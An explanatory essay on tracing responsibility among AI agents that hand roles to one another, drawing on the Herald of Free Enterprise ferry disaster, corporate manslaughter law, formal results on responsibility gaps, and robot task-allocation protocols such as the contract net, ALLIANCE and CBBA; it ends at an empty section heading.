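# Tracing responsibility when roles shift among cooperating AI agents

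## What has to be traced when roles move between agents

When a job shared by cooperating AI agents goes wrong, tracing responsibility means working out which agent caused the bad outcome, which one should have prevented it, and which person or company must answer for it. This is much like investigating an accident at a firm or on a ship. It becomes harder when the agents switch roles during the job, because an investigator then needs to know which agent held which role at the moment things went wrong.

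An *agent* is a robot or a program built on a language model that chooses its own actions to carry out a task. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, identify agents by a loop in which the program plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. A *principal* is the person, firm or agent on whose behalf an agent acts. Reid and colleagues reserve the term for humans and organisations, but the wider sense is useful because one agent often works for another.

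Teams of agents divide their work into *roles*. A role is a named part, such as planner or checker, with tasks and duties. A *duty* is something the role's holder must do or prevent. For example, a checker must stop wrong payments. Accounts departments have long separated preparing a payment from approving it, and Reid and colleagues count this separation among the habits that firms can extend to agents without reinventing anything. In many teams, an *orchestrator*, which is either an agent or an ordinary program, assigns tasks and roles to the others while the job runs. A *handoff* is the moment a task or role passes from one agent to another.

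*Delegation* is a grant of authority from a principal to an agent, which the agent may pass on in part. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind stress that a delegator assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the task. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may access, starts from contract law, where delegating means transferring a contractual duty to another party. *PROV-DM* (2013), a data standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines delegation so that the delegator "retains some responsibility for the outcome". Under the W3C definition, delegation therefore adds a responsible party without removing any.

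Investigators work from records. A *log* is a stored record of events, such as messages, outputs and tool calls (an agent's requests to other software, for instance a payment system). A *trace* is the log of one run, with its events linked in order or by cause. *Provenance* is a record of the data, actions and agents involved in producing a result. PROV-DM is a common format for provenance across different systems, in which "agent" can mean a person or organisation as well as software.

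### Four questions inside one

The word "responsible" has four senses, which the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated in 1968 with a story about a drunken sea captain. Deborah G. Johnson retells it in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The man's role as captain made him responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, meaning that he caused it. Courts held him legally responsible, meaning that he was liable. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he had the mental capacity to control them.

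Hart's captain kept one post for the whole voyage, so nobody in the story has to ask who appointed him, or whether he was still captain when the ship went down. With agents that swap roles, an investigator has to ask both. Capacity matters less, because one can trace a failure without first settling whether a language model can deserve blame. That leaves four questions:

1. Cause: whose action or omission caused the outcome?
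2. Duty: which agent held the relevant duty at that moment?
3. Assignment: who gave that agent the duty?
4. Answerability: which person or firm must answer for the outcome?

The answers can name four different parties. An agent has *causal involvement* when the outcome depended on what it did or omitted, whether or not it did wrong. In Johnson's example, a driver who fails to stop at a stop sign because of a heart attack causes an accident but may deserve no blame. An agent can also neglect its duty without affecting the outcome, as when a checker skips its checks on a day when every payment happens to be correct.

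*Accountability* is a social obligation to explain an outcome and bear its consequences, while *liability* is a legal obligation to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. Strict liability doesn't require fault, so a company may have to pay for harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe. Sometimes it is fair to hold a group responsible but not any single member of it, which philosophers call the problem of many hands.

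### When the organisation chart stops working

If roles never change, an organisation chart shows in advance who has each duty and who assigned it. The chart lists agent B as the checker and the finance manager as the person who appointed B, and both entries stay correct all day. If something goes wrong, the investigator needs the log only to find the cause.

When roles are fixed, the duty question has one answer, the name of the agent that holds the checker role. Once an orchestrator can reassign roles during a run, the answer depends on the time and may change from one second to the next. The assigner can change too. For example, a person may have given B the role, and the orchestrator may have given it to B's successor.

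Orchestrators have good reasons to reassign work, and Tomašev and colleagues list many of them: the client changes the specification, an outside service fails, a more urgent task arrives, or an agent slows down, overspends its budget or stops replying. They also suggest agreements with a clause under which the task passes automatically to a named backup agent if the first agent misses a deadline. Nobody then makes a decision at the moment of the handoff, so tracing who assigned the task means finding who agreed to the clause, perhaps days earlier.

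Permissions go out of date in the same way. Reid and colleagues describe a company whose purchasing agent may spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through a negotiation that takes a few days, the company notices that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. But the agent checked its limit only at the start, and it closes a deal above the corrected figure. An investigator has to say which moment counts, because the limit was $20,000 when the agent checked it and $10,000 when the agent closed the deal.

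### A payment that nobody checked

In an invented example, a company pays its suppliers through a team of agents. Agent A prepares payments. The checker compares each payment with its invoice and has five seconds to block a wrong one before the payment software sends it. A planner, acting as orchestrator, gives the checker role to agent B at 10:00:00.

Two minutes later B is running slowly, and the planner decides to move the role to agent C. At 10:02:14 it sends B a message to stop and C a message to start. B receives its message at 10:02:15 and stops at once, but C's message sits in a queue until 10:02:31, so for sixteen seconds no agent is checking anything. During that time A, which has been preparing the payment for a $4,200 invoice, submits it with an extra zero. No agent blocks it, and five seconds later $42,000 leaves the company's account.

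An ordinary system might keep this log:

| Time | Component | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Planner | Message to B: take the checker role |
| 10:02:10 | A | Tool call: read invoice 118. Result: $4,200 due |
| 10:02:14 | Planner | Message to B: stop checking |
| 10:02:14 | Planner | Message to C: take the checker role |
| 10:02:21 | A | Tool call: submit payment 118, $42,000 |
| 10:02:26 | Payment software | Payment 118 sent |
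| 10:02:33 | C | Tool call: list payments awaiting a check. Result: none |

The log is fairly good evidence of cause. A read one amount and submitted another, and the right sum would have gone out without that error. If B would have caught the mistake, the planner and B are also causally involved, though B only followed an instruction. C's involvement is harder to determine because the log doesn't record when the message to C arrived. C's first action at 10:02:33 is equally consistent with a late delivery and with C receiving the message immediately and sitting idle for nineteen seconds.

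Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways the search for a cause can fail. The record may have gaps, as with C's message. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may still be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better logging helps with gaps in the record, but it can't identify a culprit when there isn't one.

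Duty is where the log lets the investigator down. Who was the checker at 10:02:26, when the money left? That depends on a rule about when a role moves, and the company may never have written one:

| When does the role move? | Checker at 10:02:26 |
|---|---|
| When the planner sends the messages | C |
| When the new holder receives its message | B |
| For each agent, when it receives its own message | Nobody |

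Under the first rule, C was failing in a duty it had not yet been notified of. Under the second, B was failing in a duty it had just been told to drop. Under the third, no checker neglected a duty, and an investigator would look next at the planner or the people who designed the handoff. The planner would have avoided the gap if it had released B only after C confirmed, though both agents would then have checked the same payments for a few seconds.

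*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if records lack a field on which a rule depends, nobody can decide from them whether the system complied, however many events they contain. The company's records don't show who held the role at each moment, so logging more events without that field would not help. The paper also notes that handoffs and approvals are among the events that existing tools often leave out or represent poorly.

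A provenance standard such as PROV-DM helps only partly. It can record that an agent had the role of checker in an activity and that it acted on another's behalf. The delegation link has fields for the delegate, the party it acts for and the activity, but no time field of its own. The company could add a time as a custom attribute, or split the activity "checking payments" at the handoff and give each half a start and an end. Either way, somebody must first decide when the handoff took place, which is the point in dispute. W3C also acknowledges that the record doesn't show who bears the responsibility or how much of it. In its example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university, and all four are responsible in some way.

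The log is enough to answer only part of the assignment question. It shows that the planner made the immediate assignment, because the planner sent the messages. It doesn't show whether the planner had the authority to move the checker role, or whether a person or another agent had told it to. Nian and colleagues give a similar case, in which a log contains one agent's request to an outside service but no sign that a different agent had started the task. There is also a formal proof that an ordinary trace can fit two different lines of authority equally well.

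The log doesn't record who is answerable for each agent. This matters a great deal if C belongs to an outside supplier, but hardly at all if one company runs every agent, since everyone then knows whose money and agents were involved. Reid and colleagues describe how investigators can identify the agent at fault and still fail to trace it to a principal, because several principals share one account, because the agent serves several principals and nobody records which one each task was for, or because the agent's identifier isn't linked to any owner.

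*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes two separate records to deal with this. An ownership record ties the agent to the human responsible for it. A delegation record gives the agent a specific right for a fixed period, after which the right lapses. In the paper's example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000. With both records, an investigator could trace C to a named person even after C's permission had expired. The dates would help less with the question of duty, because the planner moved the checker role on the spot and an expiry date set beforehand could not have reflected that change. An ownership record also does not settle the owner's legal liability, which depends on the law.

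### Why this is a practical matter now

Most companies do not yet use agents in the way the payment example describes. Reid and colleagues consulted people in online marketplaces, insurance, finance and agent start-ups, and found that as of mid-2026 few organisations deliberately build systems of connected agents. In customer service, one agent may route a query to a specialist agent, typically in a single handoff that passes on the whole context. Often only one agent is active at a time, and an organisation chart still works tolerably well for tracing responsibility. Programming is the exception, because commercial coding tools already start worker agents under an orchestrator and run them in parallel.

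Reid and colleagues expect agents to deal with each other increasingly across company boundaries. Each firm logs its own agents, and nobody can combine those logs without a shared system of identities and a shared log that all sides trust. If C had belonged to a supplier, the sending time of 10:02:14 would be in the payer's log and the arrival time of 10:02:31 in the supplier's. The two firms' clocks might disagree by some seconds, and each firm would have a reason to prefer its own version.

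Responsibility is harder to trace in longer chains. Tomašev and colleagues warn of an "accountability vacuum" when a user's request passes through so many agents that the user can't reasonably audit the last of them, and they call for an unalterable record of who delegated what to whom. Such a record would show that the planner gave C the checker role. To show whether C held the duty when the $42,000 left, it would also have to include when C got the message and the rule for when a role transfers.

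## The Herald of Free Enterprise and the problem of many hands

The unchecked payment resembles a real accident at sea. On the evening of 6 March 1987, the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry, left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the vehicle deck and the ship capsized within minutes. The British government's accident page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, gives the death toll as 193, five more than Mr Justice Sheen confirmed in his official inquiry report that September.

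### Who was supposed to close the doors

Closing the doors was the job of the assistant bosun, Mark Stanley (a bosun is the foreman of the deck crew). Stanley had finished cleaning, gone to his cabin and fallen asleep, and he slept through the call for the crew to take their posts for departure. The bosun, Terence Ayling, was on the vehicle deck shortly before the ship sailed and could have closed the doors himself, but he told the inquiry that this had never been part of his duties.

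A second person was supposed to make sure that Stanley did his job. Under a written instruction of July 1984, the officer in charge of loading the vehicle deck had to ensure that the doors were secure when the ship left port. That evening the chief officer, Leslie Sabel, had taken over the loading from the second officer. But the instruction was not clearly worded, and Sheen found that officers regularly ignored it. They had come to read it as requiring only that somebody be at the controls, ready to close the doors. Sabel said he had seen a man coming who he thought was Stanley, and he left.

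Sabel left because he also had to be on the bridge. The company's procedures called for an officer there about fifteen minutes before sailing, and on the Zeebrugge route the ship carried one deck officer fewer than on the Dover–Calais run. Sheen pointed out that closing the doors took less than three minutes, so he could have waited. But the officers felt under pressure to leave the berth as soon as loading finished.

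Captain David Lewry could not see the doors from the bridge, and no light there showed whether they were open. The standing orders told him to assume that the ship was ready for sea unless a head of department reported a problem. Nobody did, so he sailed. Another of the company's ships had gone to sea with its doors open in 1983, again because an assistant bosun was asleep. In 1985 one of the company's captains asked for an indicator light, but managers ashore treated the request as a joke.

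Sheen blamed Stanley, Sabel and Lewry, and suspended the two officers' certificates. He also blamed the company, in which he found "the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. He answered the questions of cause, duty and assignment well, but left the fourth, answerability, to the criminal courts.

### Why the case against the company failed

Prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries (Dover) and seven individuals with manslaughter, according to Douglas's law article *Master or Servant*. The judge, Sir Michael Turner, rejected the company's argument that only a human being could commit the crime. But in October 1990 he stopped the trial, ruling that there was too little evidence to convict the company or five of the individuals, including Lewry. The prosecution then dropped its charges against the other two, the chief officer and an assistant bosun. The Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial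 in ’87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* reports that this was only the second time in British legal history that a company had faced manslaughter charges.

The obstacle was the identification doctrine, which required the prosecution to prove every element of manslaughter against one individual who counted as the company's mind before a court could convict the company. The prosecution could not combine the lesser faults of several people into one corporate crime. On the *Herald*, the evidence was strongest against two men who were far too junior to count as the company's mind. *R v Great Western Trains Co (1999)* (1999), a case note by LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, records that a court applied the identification doctrine to a rail company nine years later.

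The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, proposed a new offence of "corporate killing" in *Involuntary Manslaughter* (1996). According to The Independent, the Commission attributed the lack of successful prosecutions to the need to find a single "controlling mind" who had unlawfully caused the deaths, which was extremely difficult. A large company that spread its safety duties widely was therefore harder to convict than a small one whose owner ran everything.

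Parliament changed this with the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007. An organisation is now guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care to the victim. Prosecutors no longer need one guilty director, but senior management's part must be a substantial element of the breach. The offence applies only to organisations, and the penalty is an unlimited fine. Under this law, a jury in the *Herald* case could have weighed the thin staffing, the standing orders and the missing light together as faults of the company.

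### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson had described the underlying problem seven years before the ferry sank, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he wrote, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Thompson still wanted to judge people individually. He held an official responsible for an outcome if he or she contributed to it and did not act out of excusable ignorance or under compulsion, even if others contributed too.

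Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She described it as one of four barriers to accountability, since large teams and several companies usually build a system together. The second is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, so that nobody has to answer for them. The third is the use of the computer as a scapegoat, and the fourth is that software producers claim the rights of ownership while disclaiming liability for what their products do. All four apply easily to a team of agents, where a firm can blame a wrong payment on the model's unavoidable errors and the model's maker can cite its terms of service.

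In *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, observed that the more people share responsibility for something, the less each seems to bear. He distinguished four ways to assign responsibility: to the organisation itself, to the person at the top, to every member equally, or to each member for his or her own contribution. The *Herald* prosecutors pursued the organisation and the individual contributors at once, and failed to convict either.

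The strict definition, with a responsible group and no responsible member, comes from Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015). For an individual to be blameworthy, they require five things: the capacity to act responsibly, a causal contribution, knowledge, freedom to act otherwise, and wrongdoing. All four men on the *Herald* had the capacity. The other conditions come out roughly like this:

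| | Contributed | Knew of the danger | Could have acted otherwise | Did wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley, assistant bosun | Yes | No, he was asleep | Only before he fell asleep | Yes, he missed his post |
| Ayling, bosun | Yes, by omission | He saw the open doors but could expect Stanley to come | Yes | Doubtful, since by custom it wasn't his job |
| Sabel, chief officer | Yes | He knew the doors were still open when he left | Yes, though he was due on the bridge | Yes, he left without making sure that the doors were closed |
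| Lewry, captain | Yes, he sailed | No report and no light | Yes, he could have asked | Yes, according to Sheen |

Sabel arguably meets all five conditions, and so does Stanley if he should have made sure that he would wake. So the sinking is not strictly a problem of many hands under this definition, even though it is a natural example of one. The definition fits a different outcome better: the company ran ferries that could sail with open doors without the captain knowing. Many people had contributed to that over several years, and it is much harder to find one who meets all five conditions. Whether there is anyone to blame therefore depends partly on which outcome an investigator chooses to explain.

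### What logicians have proved

Logicians use a thinner notion of responsibility, which lets them prove results about it. In most of this work, an agent is *counterfactually responsible* for an outcome if at some point it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the other agents did. A *responsibility gap*, or void, arises when no agent is responsible for an outcome that has occurred, and *diffusion* arises when two or more agents are.

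In *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018), Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees studied groups whose members all judge an option at the same time against fixed criteria. Suppose three agents vote on whether a payment has the right amount, the right supplier and a valid order, with a majority settling each point. The first agent objects only to the amount, the second only to the supplier and the third only to the order. Each point passes two to one, so the payment goes out even though all three agents think it is wrong.

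In such groups almost no member can guarantee anything. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) explains that Braham and van Hees therefore count a member as responsible if it failed to take the most effective action against the outcome. Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure never leaves a void and never "fragments" responsibility, it must be a dictatorship, in which one member determines the decision. Responsibility is fragmented when different members are responsible for different aspects of the result.

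Other procedures run in steps. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) consider yes-or-no decisions in which agents may act simultaneously within a step and everyone knows what happened in earlier steps. They prove that such a procedure has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible run reaches a point where some agent can secure either outcome on its own. In their three-agent example, a two-member Senate votes by secret ballot and the Vice President breaks ties. If the senators disagree, the Vice President decides alone and is responsible. If they agree, nobody is responsible, because neither senator could have forced the opposite result.

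*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) gives a companion result for procedures in which agents act one at a time, each knows every earlier action, and those actions alone determine the outcome. Any such procedure without diffusion must again be an elected dictatorship, and if there are only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start. With three agents, the dictator can be determined during the procedure. In one example, a colonial assembly sends a bill either to the king, who decides, or to the governor, who can return it to the assembly for a final vote or pass it on to the king. Whoever makes the final decision is the only one responsible, because nobody else could ever have guaranteed the opposite result.

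The diffusion theorem does not cover a secret majority vote among three agents, because the voters act simultaneously. Such a vote avoids diffusion, but only because no voter can guarantee the result, so nobody is responsible.

These results affect who is responsible after a task is delegated. Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can either decide a matter or hand it to a committee of three. The dean is responsible whatever the committee does, because the dean could have settled the matter personally. By the same reasoning, a planner remains responsible for what its checker lets through if it could have blocked the $42,000 payment on its own, but not if it could only choose which agent did the checking. An investigator would therefore need a record of what the planner was able to do as well as what it did.

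Counterfactual responsibility measures power, however, and is a poor guide to fault. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of a driver who brakes at a yellow light and is struck by a lorry too heavy to stop. The driver who braked is responsible, because driving on would have prevented the collision, and the lorry driver is not. The result for the *Herald* is just as odd. Stanley, Ayling and Sabel could each have closed the doors and Lewry could have stayed at the berth, so all four are responsible. Unless one counts their power to cancel the sailing, the managers ashore are not, because installing a light on the bridge would not have guaranteed that the captain looked at it.

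### Being responsible for the fact that nobody is

Someone who could not have prevented an outcome may still have been able to ensure that somebody would be responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov call this second-order responsibility. Their example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the paper had an assigned reviewer, that reviewer is responsible, but if the chair never assigned one, nobody is, and the chair is second-order responsible for that gap. The planner in the payment example is in much the same position as the chair, because the way it handed over the role left sixteen seconds in which no agent was checking.

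Their formal illustration has three factories on a river. Each holds 20 kg of a pollutant, and 15 kg is enough to kill the fish. The factories decide in the order A, B, C, and each knows what the earlier ones did:

- If only C dumps its waste, C is responsible, because by then it alone could have saved the fish.
- If A holds back and B dumps, nobody is responsible. B could not have guaranteed the fish's survival, because C might have dumped anyway, and C came too late to save them. But B is second-order responsible, because if it had held back, any later death would have been C's responsibility.
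- If A dumps, nobody is responsible at the first or second order. A is third-order responsible, since it could have avoided that situation by holding back.

The theorem generalises this pattern. Suppose *n* agents each act exactly once in a fixed order, each knows all the earlier actions, and at least one combination of actions avoids the harm. Then for every harmful outcome, at least one agent is responsible at order *n* or lower, so in a team of three, someone is always responsible at the third order or lower.

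Teams that reassign roles rarely meet those assumptions. Their agents act many times, the sequence changes during the job, and an agent often doesn't know what the others have done, just as the planner didn't know that C's message was stuck in a queue. Jiang and Naumov cite an earlier theorem by Shi that allows agents to act repeatedly, but its guarantee holds only at an order one below the number of ways the process can end. For a long job, that order is so large that the guarantee means very little.

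The order in which agents act can change who is responsible, even when their actions stay the same. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion*, Ann, Bob and Charles are a dance team that avoids disqualification only if a woman and a man wear the same colour. They turn up in three different colours. If they chose independently, no one is responsible. If Ann chose first, then Bob, then Charles, both men are responsible, because each could have matched her. If Ann chose last, she alone is responsible. An investigator whose log lists the right actions in the wrong order can therefore blame the wrong agent.

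A fixed order doesn't always close the gap. In many US states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor agree. If both refuse, neither is responsible for the execution in the counterfactual sense, whichever goes first. There is also unlikely to be a quick general way to check a design for gaps in advance. Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether orders of responsibility up to *d* are enough to close every gap is Π<sub>2*d*+1</sub>-complete. Researchers believe such problems have no efficient general solution, and they become harder as *d* grows.

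### Machines that learn

"Responsibility gap" also has an older meaning, which concerns the kind of agent involved rather than the number of agents. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He assumed that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can know and control what it will do. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict its behaviour well enough to be responsible for it. The machine can't sensibly be blamed either. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible for what they do.

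Deborah Johnson replied in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether there is a responsibility gap depends on human choices. People decide whether to release a machine they don't fully understand, and they can agree beforehand who will answer for it. The *Herald* case supports her on one point. Managers could not have predicted which evening an assistant bosun would oversleep, but they had reason to know that one might, because it had happened in 1983. If blame requires only that a kind of failure was foreseeable, Matthias's condition is too strict. His argument still applies where a learning machine fails in a way that nobody had reason to expect.

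### Do agent teams lack a chain of command?

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) goes further, arguing that teams of agents lack a remedy available to human organisations, where the chain of command eases the problem of many hands by determining who bears ultimate responsibility. In a team of agents, the paper argues, control is spread out and no agent determines the outcome alone. An orchestrator has nominal authority but has little access to its sub-agents' reasoning, while a sub-agent controls its own task but lacks the wider context. The paper supports this contrast between human organisations and teams of agents with a single citation and no data. Its claim covers only teams of language-model agents whose orchestrator splits up a goal and delegates the parts, and excludes teams with fixed patterns of delegation.

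The contrast is too generous to human organisations. The *Herald* had as clear a chain of command as any workplace, with a captain at the top, and the criminal case against him failed for lack of evidence. He also had the orchestrator's difficulty, because he had authority over a deck he couldn't see. Thompson had already criticised simply blaming the person at the top. He argued that senior officials often can't know what their subordinates are doing, and that "taking responsibility" can become a ritual that ends the inquiry without consequences for the leader.

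The claim about agents is overstated too. An orchestrator and the sub-agents it delegates to, which may delegate further, already form a hierarchy. Designers can choose whether one agent has the final say, and Naumov and Tao's elected dictatorships illustrate that choice. Solozobov also expects attribution to become possible once agents keep linked records of each delegation, though harder as the chains grow longer and branch more. If so, the main obstacle is the lack of such records.

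Two differences remain between the ship's crew and a team of agents. Sheen could suspend an officer's certificate, and that threat gives other officers a reason to take their duties seriously. Suspending an agent puts no comparable pressure on other agents, so a chain of command among agents has to end with a person or a firm that can bear the consequences. Sheen could also question the crew, and their testimony could show that officers were ignoring the written instruction of July 1984, which he could not have learned from the instruction itself. Solozobov notes that an agent's grounds for acting often exist only in prompts and working memory that the system discards when the task is done. The proposed records would preserve what each agent had authority to do and which part of the result it produced. An investigator would have to compare those records over many jobs, including successful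 ones, to discover that a team had drifted from its written rules.

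## Robot teams that reassign tasks by auction

On the *Herald*, closing the doors was one man's job for the whole voyage, but since 1980 engineers have designed teams of machines in which a job may belong to one member for only a few seconds. Deciding which robot does which task, usually at the lowest cost or in the shortest time, is called *multi-robot task allocation*. In *Task Allocation using a Team of Robots*, Aziz, Pal and colleagues (2022) list reasons why an allocation may not last: a fault reduces what a robot can do, new robots or tasks arrive, or the team learns more about its surroundings. Systems differ in who decides to reassign a task, and this heavily affects what evidence an investigator has.

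### Awards and contracts

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, described a network of computers that share out work by negotiation. Any computer, or node, can be the manager of a task, which hands it out and monitors it, or the contractor, which carries it out. A node is often both at once, for different tasks. The negotiation takes three messages:

1. The manager announces the task, with the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline.
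2. An idle node that meets the conditions chooses a task and sends a bid describing its relevant abilities.
3. The manager chooses a bidder and sends it an award, with the data it needs to start.

In Smith's simulation, a network of sensors maps vehicle traffic. Node 25 announces contract 22-3-1 for collecting signals in its area. Node 42 bids by listing its position and three sensors, and node 25 awards it the contract, naming the two sensors it must use. A contractor can split its task and auction the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts. If a contractor fails, its manager can detect the failure and announce the task again.

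The award message clearly shows who was assigned a task, because it names both parties and the contract, but it is weaker evidence of who was doing the work. Bids are binding and a node can win several contracts, so a contract may wait in the node's queue for some time before work starts. The contractor also doesn't formally accept an ordinary award, although when a manager gives it a task directly, without an auction, it does reply and can refuse with a reason. To save messages, Smith also left out a central register of contracts and notices to unsuccessful bidders. If nodes 25 and 42 both lost their logs, the other nodes' logs would show that node 25 had announced the task but not who got it.

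In *Sold!*, Gerkey and Matarić (2002) adapted the contract net to physical robots in a system called MURDOCH. An auctioneer publishes a task on behalf of a user or a larger task. Each capable robot scores its own fitness, for example by its distance from the target, and bids that score. After 1.5 seconds, the auctioneer announces the winner and gives it a time-limited contract. The auctioneer then monitors progress and periodically renews the contract, and the winner acknowledges each renewal. If an acknowledgement doesn't arrive or progress is too slow, the auctioneer can give the task to another robot. The original robot stops when its contract runs out.

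Gerkey and Matarić tested this with a box so large that the robots pushing it couldn't see past it. Two robots pushed while a third, the watcher, stood on the far side, where it could see both the goal and the angle of the box. The watcher auctioned the pushing in three-second contracts. In one trial the researchers switched off a pusher, and the other carried on alone until they switched the first back on and the team finished together. They also designed a harder test, in which they cut the power to a robot's motors but left its radio on. The robot kept reporting that it was fit for work, so its messages were poor evidence of its performance, and the watcher had to notice the lack of progress instead.

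Contract expiry times help an investigator because they limit how long a disputed handoff can last. If a renewal reaches the winning robot but the acknowledgement is lost, the auctioneer may auction the task again while the first robot's contract is still valid, leaving two robots with the same task. With three-second contracts, the overlap lasts only a few seconds, and the investigator can work out when it must have ended even if the first robot's log is missing.

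MURDOCH has a different gap in its records, which don't list who received each message. Its robots send a message to, for example, every idle robot with a camera, and never address one another by name. To identify the recipients, an investigator would need to know which robots were listening for that kind of message at the time.

### Takeovers without an award

Parker thought that negotiation schemes paid too little attention to what happens after the award, since they usually assumed that the winner would eventually finish. Parker, in *ALLIANCE* (1998), described a system with no auctioneer and no two-way conversations. Each robot keeps a number, called its motivation, for every task it can do, and starts a task when that number passes a threshold. At each step the robot updates the number like this:

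*new motivation = (old motivation + impatience) × needed × free × not just claimed × not given up*

The last four terms are each 1 or 0, so any of them can reset the motivation to zero. This happens if the task no longer needs doing, or if the robot is busy with something else, hears for the first time that a particular teammate has started the task, or has decided to give it up. Impatience grows quickly when nobody is doing the task and more slowly while a teammate reports working on it. A teammate's reports slow it only for a limited time, so a robot that keeps failing can't block a task forever.

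In Parker's example, one robot unloads boxes from a truck and another carries them to a conveyor belt. Dirt covers the first robot's camera, so it stops finding boxes. It hasn't detected the fault and keeps trying, while the second robot's motivation rises until it starts unloading too. The first robot gives up once it has tried for a set time and detects that a teammate has taken over. It may also give up without a takeover if the task is taking too long. Two robots can therefore have the same task at the same time in normal operation. Parker's proof that a team will complete its mission, under certain conditions and barring robot failures, covers the case where one robot takes over a task and the other doesn't give it up.

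Parker also tried the system on three real robots, which had to find two mock waste spills, move them and report progress every few minutes. When Parker removed the robot moving one spill, the robot that had been reporting took over the move. That left no robot dedicated to reporting, so the two remaining robots had to interrupt their work to report. The removal changed two roles, but a log of it alone would directly explain only one of the changes.

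An award and a takeover leave different evidence:

| | Award in the contract net or MURDOCH | Takeover in ALLIANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Who assigned the task? | A manager or auctioneer | Nobody; the robot selected itself |
| When did the new holder start? | At or after the award | When its motivation passed the threshold |
| When did the old holder stop? | At a termination message or, in MURDOCH, when the contract expired | When it gave up, possibly much later |
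| Why did the task move? | The bids, or a missed renewal | The motivation levels, if the robot stored them |

ALLIANCE robots regularly broadcast what they are doing, so their teammates' logs could show that two robots were unloading the truck at once. But no robot sends a message telling the first one to stop or explaining the takeover. Parker recorded the motivation levels throughout the experiments, and an investigator can use them to see a takeover building up. Without them, a justified takeover from a robot with a dirty camera looks the same as a hasty one by a robot whose impatience rate is too high. An extended version lets robots adjust those rates from experience, so an investigator would also need to know the rates at the time of the takeover.

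### Bidding without an auctioneer

*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) describes how robots can bid for tasks without an auctioneer. It presents one algorithm for robots that take a single task each and another, the *consensus-based bundle algorithm* (CBBA), for robots that take several. In CBBA, every robot keeps its own copy of the auction results, and the robots compare copies until they agree.

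Each robot stores its bundle (its tasks in the order it added them), its path (the order in which it will do them), the highest bid it knows of for each task, and the robot that made that bid. It also keeps track of how recent its information is. *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026), which applies the method to satellites, describes two alternating phases: the robots first build their bundles without communicating, then resolve conflicts by sending messages between pairs. In order, the steps are:

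1. A robot calculates how much each available task would add to its total score, given the tasks already in its bundle.
2. From the tasks for which it can beat the highest bid it knows of, it adds the most valuable one and lists itself as the winner. It repeats steps 1 and 2 until its bundle is full or it can't win anything more.
3. It exchanges its lists of bids and winners with its neighbours.
4. For each task, it follows fixed rules to keep its own entry, copy the neighbour's or clear the entry. Broadly, a higher bid beats a lower one and newer information replaces older.
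5. If it has lost a task, it releases that task and every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those later bids on the assumption that it would do the lost task too.
6. It goes back to step 1, and the process ends when no list changes.

If taking on one task never makes another more valuable, the auction assigns tasks just as a central planner would by repeatedly picking the best remaining pairing of robot and task.

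Step 5 can puzzle an investigator because a task may disappear from a robot's plan for a reason unrelated to that task. Versions of the algorithm also differ. *Restricted Airspace Protection using Multi-UAV Spatio-TemporalMulti-Task Allocation* (2020) uses a modified CBBA for drones in which a robot that loses any task drops its whole bundle.

In an invented example, three robots work in a factory where somebody has to close a leaking valve and inspect a pump. Each robot can take both tasks. A higher score is better, and the pump is worth less to a robot that has to visit the valve first:

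| | Valve alone | Pump alone | Pump after valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Robot 2 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Robot 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

In the first round every robot puts the valve first in its bundle and the pump second. Robot 1 wins the valve with 9. Robot 2 has the highest bid for the pump, 5, but it has lost the valve, so it must release the pump as well. It recalculates, finds that the pump alone is worth 7, and bids 7 in the second round. Robot 1 can offer only 3 and robot 3 only 4. Robot 1 gets the valve, robot 2 gets the pump and robot 3 gets nothing.

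### One task with two holders

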